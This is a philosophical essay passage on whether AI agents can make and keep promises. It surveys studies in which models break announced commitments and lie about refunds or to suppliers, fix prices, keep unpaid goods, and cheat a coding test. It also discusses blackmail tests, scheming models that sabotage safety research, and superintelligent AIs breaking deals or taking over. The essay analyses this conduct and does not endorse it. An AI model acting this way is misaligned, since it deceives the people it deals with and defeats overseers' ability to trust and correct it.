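Gauthier can also challenge his critics to give the machine a different reason to pay. They think it should pay because the seller will otherwise suffer a loss. The machine agrees that the seller will suffer a loss but does not care. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, as Bernard Williams thought, the critics have no other reason to offer, and under the standard theory the machine should keep the money. Gauthier at least tries to give it a reason that does not require it to start caring about others. If reasons do not depend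 on what an agent cares about, as Scanlon holds, the machine has a reason to pay the newcomer as well, but it still will not act on it.

A disposition to cheat only the gullible might be risky for the machine, because it could misjudge who is gullible, and experienced dealers might refuse to deal with a machine they knew to prey on others. These risks would protect the newcomer in some markets, but Danielson's results suggest that they would not protect him in every market. In Danielson's games, the conditional cooperators could see how the reciprocal cooperator treated unconditional cooperators, but they kept cooperating with it because they responded only to how it would treat them.

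Gauthier hoped that people who cooperate on fair terms would come to care about each other. For example, members of an orchestra start with an interest in playing together and often become friends. This seems true of people, but it depends on human psychology, and the argument for constrained maximization doesn't imply that a machine would develop in the same way.

Gauthier's theory has one advantage over Scanlon's for a machine without feelings. Under Scanlon's theory, the machine could owe money but might be unable to have any owed to it. Gauthier asks only whether an agent has aims and whether others gain by cooperating with it. A machine that paid in advance would then have the same claim to delivery as a human customer. Its claim would be as fragile as the human's, because it would last only as long as sellers benefited from being disposed to deliver to machines.

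## How language models treat their own promises

Gauthier's argument depends on how well others can read an agent's disposition. One way to read a language model's disposition is to count how often it breaks its word when given many chances to do so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where nine models each played six games in groups of three to five.

In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to whoever eats it, while the cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. With five diners, ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one adds only $1.20 to a diner's share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if all five order it, each comes out $2 ahead, when they could have come out $3 ahead by all ordering the cheap one.

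Each model read a prompt stating what it and the other players had publicly announced, then made its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The lowest rate was 29.4%, for one of the two Qwen models, and the highest was 68.2%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Promises that someone else wrote

Shi and colleagues wrote the models' announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same opportunities. They attached no penalty to departing from an announcement, and the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise its payout. By Searle's standards the announcements were hardly promises, because the model never intended the words to bind it.

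Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from commitments written for them would probably also break commitments they made themselves. Vanberg's experiment is a reason to doubt this, since the students in it kept their own promises much more often than promises other people had made.

The 56.6% also includes departures that harm no one. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is worth $10 if fewer than half of the players go and costs $5 otherwise, and staying home is worth nothing. Suppose three of five players, including the model, have announced that they will go. If the model stays home instead, it saves itself $5, and the other two gain $10 each instead of losing $5. The models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when profiting would harm the group. Some of this gap comes from differences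 between the games, but the lower figure is closer to what people usually mean by breaking a promise.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures, on a scale from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about it. For most models, most ratings were low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a player who thinks an announcement has no force need not mention it. People who break a promise they take seriously usually say something about it, even if they only offer an excuse. The models' silence suggests that they gave the announcements little weight, which seems reasonable given who wrote them.

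### Promises of the models' own

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models choose what to announce. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and say, announced an action, saw the others' announcements, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it learned what the others had done and rated how much it trusted each of them.

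Among groups of identical models, breach rates ranged from 0% to 98.6%, and the same model could be honest in one game and not in another. GPT-5.2 departed from 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Claude never broke its word in Weakest Link, but that game does little to test honesty. A player who believes the others does best by matching the lowest effort they have announced, so keeping its word is usually in the player's interest.

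Where breaches were most common, more than 90% were already in the agent's private plan. Such an agent is like the swindler who never means to pay, and on Searle's account the swindler has still made a promise. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses $5 unless at least one player gives up a gain of $1, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were in its plan. In that game it was more like the neighbour in Hume's harvest example, who may honestly intend to help and then reconsider. The evidence about planning is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A written plan also need not reflect how the model arrives at its choice.

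Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma shows that a breach rate means little by itself. When it played with copies of itself, it departed from its announcements 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2. But it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Llama agents earned an average of $2.99 each, almost the most they could all get, while the GPT-5.2 agents kept ordering the expensive dish and earned $2. The other diners had no complaint against a Llama agent whose order cost them less than the one it had announced. They would not have wanted it to order what it had announced, so on Searle's analysis it had not promised them anything.

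In mixed groups, broken promises did leave some agents worse off. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent earned $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned $2.37, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned $2.62. Llama was in much the same position as the seller who hands over his goods, except that people may doubt whether anyone can wrong a language model.

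### What changed after the first round

In some games, agents broke their promises much less often once they had seen what the others did. The table gives the breach rates for groups in which every agent was the same model.

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth |
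| Claude, Public Goods | 97–100% | 8% by the tenth |
| Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% by the tenth |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

(In Public Goods, players pay into a pool that grows by half before everyone shares it equally. In the Tragedy of the Commons, they fish in a lake that collapses if they take too much.)

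Agents that break nearly every promise at first and hardly any later seem to be responding to consequences. If they gave some weight to keeping their word for its own sake, they would have kept it in the first round too, before anyone had caught them breaking it. Their behavior looks like the self-interest of the buyer in the monthly sale, who pays in order to keep buying.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. They ordered it in every round and always earned $2. Their breach rate fell to zero because they stopped making promises they were not going to keep, but they never cooperated. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness still rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Others can learn something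 from an agent that honestly says it will not cooperate, but they still have no reason to cooperate with it.

Self-interest does not explain all of the results either. GPT-5.2 agents playing with their own copies kept announcing the cheap dish for ten rounds, although none of them gained from it. Each would have earned $1 more per round if all had kept their word. By the same reasoning as in the monthly sale, cooperation is worthwhile for these diners if the chance of another round is at least 79% and any breach ends cooperation for good. But the prompts for planning and choosing did not mention future rounds, so an agent may have treated each dinner as its last. Shi and colleagues also warn that the falls may reflect habits triggered by the wording of the prompt rather than strategic learning.

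### Refunds, truces and unpaid goods

Models that run a business make promises without researchers asking for them. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, a model spends a simulated year running a vending machine and is scored on its final bank balance. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely telling him that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from him.

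Later versions did not steadily improve, so a customer's dealings with one version would have revealed little about the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had also lied about paying refunds, but found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then described a return to deceptive negotiation, including an invented rival offer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5, which followed, paid its customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one.

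Some of these broken promises should never have bound anyone. Reece (2026) quotes an account of GPT-5.6 Sol proposing to its competitors that none of them sell drinks for less than $2.15. When they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Real companies are not allowed to fix prices this way, and the breach made drinks cheaper for customers, so it is hard to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol owed its competitors the higher price. Still, it proposed the agreement itself, and nothing suggests that it would have treated a lawful agreement differently.

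Newer models were no more honest with their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three colluded on prices but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 misstated the terms it had agreed to, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. This is close to what the machine buyer does, though it breaks a promise only if the model had agreed to pay. GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $14,428. Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235, less than its predecessor's $11,182, so deceiving suppliers evidently did not guarantee a good financial result.

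The models were following an instruction to make as much money as possible, and they may have treated the exercise as a game. This helps explain what they did, but it does not cancel anyone's debt. A shop assistant who has promised a refund still owes it if his manager tells him to maximise profits, because only the customer can release him from the promise. Had the customer been real, Opus 4.6 would have owed the $3.50 if it was able to make a promise, and otherwise whoever used it to run the business would have owed the money. The missing payment is not evidence either way, since an agent that breaks its promises and a machine that cannot make them could both fail to pay.

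### Promises that a chatbot cannot carry out

Language models also make promises they have no means of keeping, which fail without any temptation to break them. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" often can't do anything until the user writes again. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested chatbots on 293 requests for later action, such as reminding the user to pay the rent or remembering an allergy for next time. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their limits, failed in 45.9% of their replies, promising something they had no means of doing in 37.2% and claiming to have done it already in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4%. It usually admitted that it could not do what the user wanted or explained how the user could arrange it.

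The exact figures are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the replies, including its own, and human annotators thought it sometimes counted an honest reply as an empty promise. Even if all such disagreements were resolved in the small models' favour, they would still have failed at least 31.5% of the time. The researchers also wrote more than half of the requests themselves. On requests taken from real commands to voice assistants, the small models failed 26.2% of the time.

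Tang and colleagues then added a short paragraph to the prompt, stating that the chatbot runs only when the user sends a message, remembers no past conversations and cannot contact anyone. The failure rate fell to 25.0% for the small models and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The promises that disappeared could have been sincere but based on a mistake about what the chatbot could do. The rest are harder to excuse, because the prompt had already stated the chatbot's limits. Perhaps, like "yours sincerely" in a letter, "I'll remind you" was just what people usually write in reply to such a request.

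When the small models did have a scheduling tool, the added facts made no difference to how often they failed. They did not use the tool in 7.6% of the cases where they promised something that required it, excluding replies that mainly asked for details, such as what time to send the reminder. A stricter instruction, never to promise a later action without scheduling it, reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points but made the models turn down more requests they could have met. Having a program check each reply and send faulty ones back for rewriting worked better, although it removed the false promises without setting any reminders.

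Being unable to keep a promise does not always release whoever made it. A theatre that sells the same seat twice cannot seat both customers, but it owes the second one something. When a chatbot promises a reminder that nobody will send, the company that offers the chatbot to the public could have known this from the start and told users. Users therefore have a stronger complaint against the company than in Löhr's example, where nobody could foresee what the assistant would do.

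### Who can cancel a promise

A promisor has to know whom it owes the promise to, as well as what it promised, because a bystander cannot release it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models respect this limit. They put six models in a simulated workplace chat where the assistant had made an employee a promise, such as to book a room once the agenda was final. Someone then cancelled the request, and a few messages later the agenda was ready.

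The small models often carried out promises that no longer bound them. After the employee had cancelled in plain words, Qwen3.5-9B still did what it had promised, such as booking a room, in 69% of runs. It typically replied that it understood and would not make the booking, and then made it anyway. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never did this, but they let the wrong people cancel. When a colleague with no say in the matter told them not to bother, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, mostly without checking with the employee. When the employee's manager told them, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs.

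A manager may well have authority over bookings, so Wei et al. did not count obeying the manager as an error unless company policy ruled it out. Obeying a colleague is more clearly an error, as it is in another case where the employee cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two-thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

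Dropping a promise on the wrong person's word reveals more about an agent's grasp of obligation than breaking one does. A person who breaks a promise may still understand that he owes it, but someone who thinks any bystander can cancel it has not grasped that he owes it to a particular person. The larger models, however, seem to have had this concept without applying it. They mostly stopped making the error when given a paragraph of policy stating that only the person who made the request, or someone that person named, could cancel it. With the policy, GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81% of cases correctly, up from 50%. Before that, the models may have lacked the rule, or they may have assumed that an assistant should obey whoever spoke last.

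The policy did not help the small models with cancelled promises, because their difficulty was keeping track. Wei and colleagues gave the models a ledger for recording each promise and any change to it. With the ledger alone, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of cancelled promises, down from 67%. These figures include cancellations by the employee and by people the employee had named. But the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, and then acted on those cancellations. GPT-6 Luna did best with both the policy and the ledger, handling 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

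The ledger takes over part of what conscience does for people, since it brings the promise back to the agent's attention when the time comes. It has nothing to do with feeling. It also differs from conscience in giving the agent no motive, which hardly mattered here because nobody had offered the assistant anything for not booking the room. (The researchers also wrote the assistant's promise for it, though this time in reply to a request that somebody had made.)

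### Emotion-like states and cheating

Researchers who look inside models can study whether something like an emotion could supply the motive. In a blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic showed that artificially strengthening an emotion-like pattern can change what a model does, although The Decoder notes that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail. Anthropic also found that, across a large collection of documents, each pattern was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

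Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to a broken agreement. The model had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no proper solution could meet. As its attempts failed, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger, and the model then found a trick that passed the tests without solving the problem. Submitting such a program amounts to falsely claiming to have done the job. The rise alone does not prove that the pattern caused the cheating, but the blackmail results make that explanation more plausible.

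Frank valued emotions because guilt keeps people honest when cheating would benefit them. In both of Anthropic's tests, the emotion-like state had the opposite effect, as desperation often does in people. A buyer with functional emotions might therefore be less reliable than one with none, especially if it was short of money when payment was due.

Neither test involved a promise. A direct test of Frank's idea would be to give a model a reason to break an agreement it had made, strengthen whatever internal pattern corresponds to guilt, and check whether it kept the agreement more often. If it did, the model would have a working substitute for one human motive, whether or not it felt guilty. The pattern would have to be active when the promise came due, not only when the model made it. But the patterns that Anthropic found mostly follow the text the model is processing at the time, so a model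 might need something like the ledger to bring the promise back into that text before any guilt-like state could affect what it did.

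## When to rely on an agreement with an AI

Until somebody runs that test, sellers won't know what would make the machine pay when they decide whether to deliver. They may not need to know, since people rely every day on objects that can't make promises, such as bridges and batteries.

Philosophers usually distinguish this kind of reliance from trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours could use it as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed but not betrayed them. Baier thought that trusting people means relying on their good will, which a machine that cares about nobody does not have.

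Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) explains trust in terms of commitment rather than good will. We trust a person to do something when we believe she has a commitment to do it and rely on her to meet it, and we distrust her when we believe this but don't rely on her to meet it. Kant had no commitment to his neighbours to go for a walk, so it would have made no sense for them to trust or distrust him to do so. Hawley's account fits dealings between strangers better than Baier's does, since a customer can trust a bank without supposing that it wishes him well. It also doesn't require the trusted party to have any feelings.

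If the machine owes nothing, then the seller can rely on it but would be mistaken to trust it. The difference matters even if the machine pays as often as a person would. If it keeps the money, he has no complaint against it, so he needs a remedy against somebody else or protection arranged in advance. The machine's "I promise" is also weaker evidence that he will be paid. A person who says "I promise" accepts that she will have to answer for a breach, which is some reason to expect her to keep her word. When a machine that owes nothing says it, the words are evidence of payment only because payment has tended to follow them, and breach rates vary so much between situations that a good record in one is weak evidence about another.

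### The seller's threshold

The seller stands to gain 20 if the buyer pays and lose 40 if he doesn't, so he needs the chance of payment to be above two-thirds. More generally, if non-payment would cost him *L*, the chance has to be above *L*/(*L* + 20). He can look for a more reliable buyer or arrange to lose less if he isn't paid.

| Arrangement | Seller's average loss if the machine does not pay | Chance of payment he needs |
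| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery on a bare promise | 40 | 67% |
| Fine that goes to the state | 40 | 67% |
| Deposit of 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Deposit of 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Court that recovers the 60 half the time | 10 | 33% |
| Ten batches, with no payment for the first | 4 | 17% |

The deposit counts towards the price, and it protects the seller more than it motivates the machine to pay. After paying 20 and receiving the goods, the machine can still save 40 by not paying the rest. If it only ranks payoffs, it will do that, and the seller will lose 20. A deposit of 40 would protect the seller from a loss even if the machine didn't pay the rest. But the machine would still gain by cheating unless the deposit were 60, which is the full price, so it would no longer be buying on credit.

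A fine that goes to the state doesn't compensate the seller, but it can make the machine more likely to pay. Suppose the machine owes the seller 60 and the authorities catch half of all defaulters. A fine of 120 then costs a defaulter 60 on average, the same as paying the seller, so any higher fine makes paying the better choice. A court that recovers the 60 half the time reduces the seller's losses, but the machine still gains by defaulting, because it saves 60 and loses only 30 on average.

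Delivery in stages works if the goods are divisible, but it doesn't help someone selling a painting. Suppose the seller sends ten batches, each of which costs him 4 and sells for 6, and the machine must pay for each batch before it gets the next. If the machine never pays, he loses only 4. If it stops paying at the third batch, he breaks even, and if it stops later, he makes a profit. The machine could still keep the tenth batch without paying, since it has no later batch to lose. A deposit of 6 would cover that, though the machine would then have to rely on the seller.

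Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to make certain breaches impossible. They point out that even if the law gave an AI agent obligations, the agent might have no reason to care about breaking them. In their system, the agent works inside software called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract's terms, and the Airlock checks the proof.

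In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks the rating, no valid proof exists that the booking is allowed, so the booking does not go through. The agency's 300-euro fee stays in escrow until the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. The Airlock checks one action at a time and never examines the agent, whereas FairBot has to prove what another program will do.

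A machine buyer that had 60 today could deposit it with the Airlock until the goods arrived. If it expected the money only tomorrow, it could accept a term forbidding it to spend the money on anything else, but the money might still not arrive. The seller would not need to assess the machine's character, but he would have to trust the checking software and the descriptions of what each action does in the world. The terms also have to be precise. In the travel example, an AI model appointed by both parties rates the hotel, and the model's rating counts as true even if the hotel is awful.

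### Promises from a future superintelligence

Deposits, courts and escrow work only if somebody can hold the machine to the terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a case in which nobody can. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that is indifferent to people but still weak enough for people to shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In return, it promises to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future that people would like.

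In this deal, people hand over everything at once and have no way to make the AI keep its side afterwards. If losing control of the future would be a hundred times as bad as the deal would be good, the deal is worth making only if the chance that the AI keeps its word is above 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is very low. They argue that the AI would lack human honour, that it would have no practical reason to keep its word, and that people could not tell an AI that would keep the deal from one that would not.

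Yudkowsky and Soares regard honour as an accident of evolution. Keeping promises benefits people through their reputation, but the benefits come late, and natural selection could more easily produce people who dislike cheating than people who keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. Developers make AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process will produce the same dislike of cheating. They would expect an AI trained to keep deals to end up valuing something odd that merely resembled keeping deals during training.

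The missing emotion is not really what makes this AI unreliable, since they accept that an AI could get the useful effects of honour by other means. Human emotions would not make it safe either. As they point out, European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Developers also have an advantage over natural selection, because they can reward promise-keeping itself, even where cheating would have brought a benefit. But developers cannot train or test a model in the situation that matters, after it has become too powerful to punish. A model that kept every promise in training could have learned only to keep promises to people who might find out if it broke them.

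The claim about practical reasons is an extreme version of the problem with a monthly buyer that can take the goods by force. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, questions whether even a selfish superintelligence would take everything. If people can flee to rival superintelligences, competition limits what each one takes. If a single superintelligence rules everybody, it has a stake in what people produce, so it takes only a share, as a rational autocrat would. This gives it a reason to spare people but not to keep a promise to them, because it will take the share that suits it even if it promised to take less. Thompson's argument about the autocrat also assumes that people produce something worth having. If an AI doesn't need people, Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that self-interest gives it no reason to pay.

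Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might be able to bind itself, but their strongest argument is that people could not tell whether it had. Suppose a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. The AI then has a strong reason to make an honest deal. But people would hear the same words from an AI that had bound itself, one that was lying, and one that was mistaken about what it would later want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working, and the salesman's assurances do not help him estimate that chance.

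They suspect that a realistic AI would be honest only with people who could detect its lies, like a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Gauthier's machine would likewise treat the dealer and the newcomer differently. The AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't be enough, because it would show only what the AI now believes it will do, and that belief may be wrong.

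Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this argument depends on people's present ignorance. If people could work out how a young AI would reason after it matured, they could refuse to release any AI that would break the deal, and that would give an AI a real incentive to be one that keeps it. Yudkowsky and Soares see no sign that people will have this ability in time.

### Whether a later version is bound

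Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans and this persona still controls much of what they do. They expect these deals to fail as the AI becomes far more intelligent. They say we should think of the smarter version as a different person, whom the weaker one cannot necessarily bind. They note that most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

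The comparison does not distinguish between understanding too little to make a binding promise and becoming wiser after making one. A four-year-old's promise lapses mainly for the first reason. A woman who borrows money at 25 still owes it at 45, even if she has become much wiser and the loan now looks foolish to her. If an AI understood what it was promising, becoming more intelligent would not by itself release it from the promise.

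The other explanation is that the later version is a different agent. If a developer trains a new model from scratch and gives it the old one's name, the new model has promised nothing. It might still owe something, as a company that takes over another company's business often takes over its debts. A superintelligence that existed only because people had accepted its predecessor's promise would have received what they gave in exchange. On Rawls's view, it would be unfair for it to keep that benefit without honoring the promise.

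None of this makes payment more likely. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and means to give it to the peasants, but fears that he will have lost his ideals by then. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He thinks his older self ought to stay true to his ideals, but he does not count on it. An AI that sincerely wanted to bind its successors would likewise have to give someone else control over whether the agreement is kept, and its successors would have to be unable to take that control back.

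### Deals with weaker systems

If people should not deliver first to an AI that will become all-powerful, they might ask a weaker AI to deliver first. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes this. A schemer is an AI that secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In Redwood's story, set in 2028, a company uses a model called CoCo-Q for most of its research. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research without being caught. A more capable successor then takes over.

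Redwood would have offered CoCo-Q a deal in which the AI revealed that it was misaligned (had aims its developers did not intend), stopped its sabotage, and pointed out security holes. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had complied.

CoCo-Q might accept an agreement because its alternatives are poor. Redwood has in mind AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A later AI might gain that control, but it would probably have different aims and no reason to reward a predecessor it had never bargained with, whereas people already exist and can negotiate.

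In this deal the AI is the seller, since it performs today and hopes that people will keep their word later. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over, values resources in proportion to their amount, and sees a 10% chance that people will keep their word. It should then want at least a tenth of what it would gain by taking over. An AI with modest wants, such as a data centre of its own, would settle for much less. Redwood notes that people can make up for low credibility by offering more, but that too generous an offer is itself hard to believe.

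A deal with an AI can fail because the AI is too weak to offer anything useful, or already strong enough to prefer its chances of taking over. If progress is fast, there may be little time between these two stages. The people negotiating may also be unable to promise what the AI wants, since no company has the authority to give away a share of the future. They may also be unable to tell whether the AI complied. A security hole is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but it may take years to establish whether an AI did its best at safety research, and people can only ever confirm that an AI has kept a promise not to seize power so far. Strength in one respect can partly offset weakness in another, but a deal is worth nothing if neither side believes the other, however large the potential gains.

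For these reasons, the first deals worth making are probably small ones in which the AI hands over something people can check at once. Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also doesn't apply to such deals, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do after it has grown.

Neither side needs feelings to make a workable agreement. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told the news site Transformer that AIs only have to "act like they're able to make deals" (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Transformer). A commenter on Nardo (2025), *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, is less sure, and compares such deals to doing business with a sociopath who feels no guilt or shame. The commenter says this is possible because sociopaths hate prison and enjoy money, and asks what would have the same effect on an AI. Pan would presumably answer that anything that reliably changes its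 behaviour would do. That is enough for relying on the AI, though it leaves open whether the AI has promised anything.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic, have tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus. According to Transformer, they gave the model the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time when they offered one, and they donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering the chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment therefore shows that a model will accept such an offer, but gives little reason to think that payment motivated it.

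Payment could also backfire. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to sell. It is also unclear whether a deal made in one conversation binds the same model in another. Redwood suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that every copy knows of it, but a copy could know of the deal and still think of it as someone else's.

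### Contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. At present an AI's owner can seize whatever it earns and forbid it to trade. They consider consciousness irrelevant as long as the AIs respond to incentives. If an AI owned property, a court would have something to take, which would help the seller in our example.

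Their larger aim is to prevent a war between humans and AIs. They model the present situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A peace treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

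Courts can, however, enforce ordinary sales, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the model, each side gains 3 from every sale, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. People and AIs would then keep the peace so that they could keep trading, just as the monthly buyer pays so that the seller will keep selling.

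Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and they are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed. With a discount factor of *d*, as in the monthly sale, all future sales together are worth at most 3/(1 − *d*), however long trade continues. This limit exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is 3,000. The condition is easier to meet if the parties trade thousands of times a day or if the sales grow in value, but for an impatient AI, peace might never become the better option.

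They acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is valuable, because neither side wants to refrain while the other attacks. The more valuable trade is, the less assurance each side needs. If lasting peace is worth 10,000 to an AI, refraining is better as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below five in six. If peace is worth only 5,100, it must think the chance is below one in eleven.

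The proposal also fails for an AI that could defeat humanity with very little effort or loss and had no use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to meet both conditions. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might leave some tasks to them so that it could concentrate on what it did best. But people might also need energy or land that the AI could put to better use, and then keeping them alive would take more resources than their work was worth. Contract rights are therefore a way of dealing with AIs of middling power. They do not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about a superintelligence, and Salib and Goldstein do not claim that they do.

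### Whether an AI can believe people

An AI that performs first has to judge, as a seller does, whether the other side will keep its word, and this is harder for the AI. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control what an AI remembers and perceives, and that researchers routinely put models into invented situations to see what they will do. An AI that receives a generous offer for admitting to sabotage therefore has good reason to suspect that the offer is another test.

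In *Being honest with AIs*, Redwood proposes three policies. First, companies would never deceive AIs about deals, which means giving up experiments with fake offers. Second, they would publish a string of characters and always tell the truth when it appears in a model's instructions. They would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages so that users could not exploit it. Third, they would compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people, particularly AIs that had been deceived. They would store the models so that later investigators could work out what each was owed.

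The compensation policy is the cleverest of the three, because it would give an AI good reason to act as if an offer were real even when it had doubts. But the compensation is limited, since no company could give an AI 80% of the world in return for giving up an 80% chance of taking it over. All three policies are also promises themselves, so an AI that doubts an offer can equally doubt the policy behind it, unless it has evidence that would be hard to fake, such as years of public discussion in its training data or a record of deals that people honoured.

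Courts could add some credibility, but an AI cannot sue. Redwood's foundation would have trustees to represent the AI's interests. In Nardo's scheme, the company instead signs contracts with several people the AI trusts. If the AI does its part, the company owes them the money, and they can sue for it. Each of them has separately promised the AI to spend the money as it wishes, but no court would enforce that promise, so the AI would be relying on their conscience. Nardo now thinks most of the credibility would come from such people rather than from the legal mechanism. Another commenter on the proposal notes that the earlier difficulty remains, because a company could show the AI a contract that nobody had signed.

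On Scanlon's account, people may owe nothing to a machine that has no feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, although they think AIs are probably not sentient and advise against making deals with AIs that may become superintelligent. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it was wrong to promise this with no intention of paying. They argue that aliens who made an honest deal with us should not have to worry that we would cheat them if we discovered they were not conscious. People who want AIs to believe them have a further reason to pay such debts, since later models will learn from the record of whether people kept their promises.

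### Training a model to keep its word

Developers could try to train a model to have the motive to keep promises that guilt gives people. If MacIntosh is right, keeping them would then be rational for the model, whether or not the training gave it any feeling.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, goes some way in this direction. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and this includes white lies. It lists keeping commitments among the basic norms that most people share, and doing what one says one will do among the habits of a good professional. But it says far more about honesty than about promises. A model that never lied would not make the swindler's promise, but like Hume's neighbour it could promise sincerely and later reconsider.

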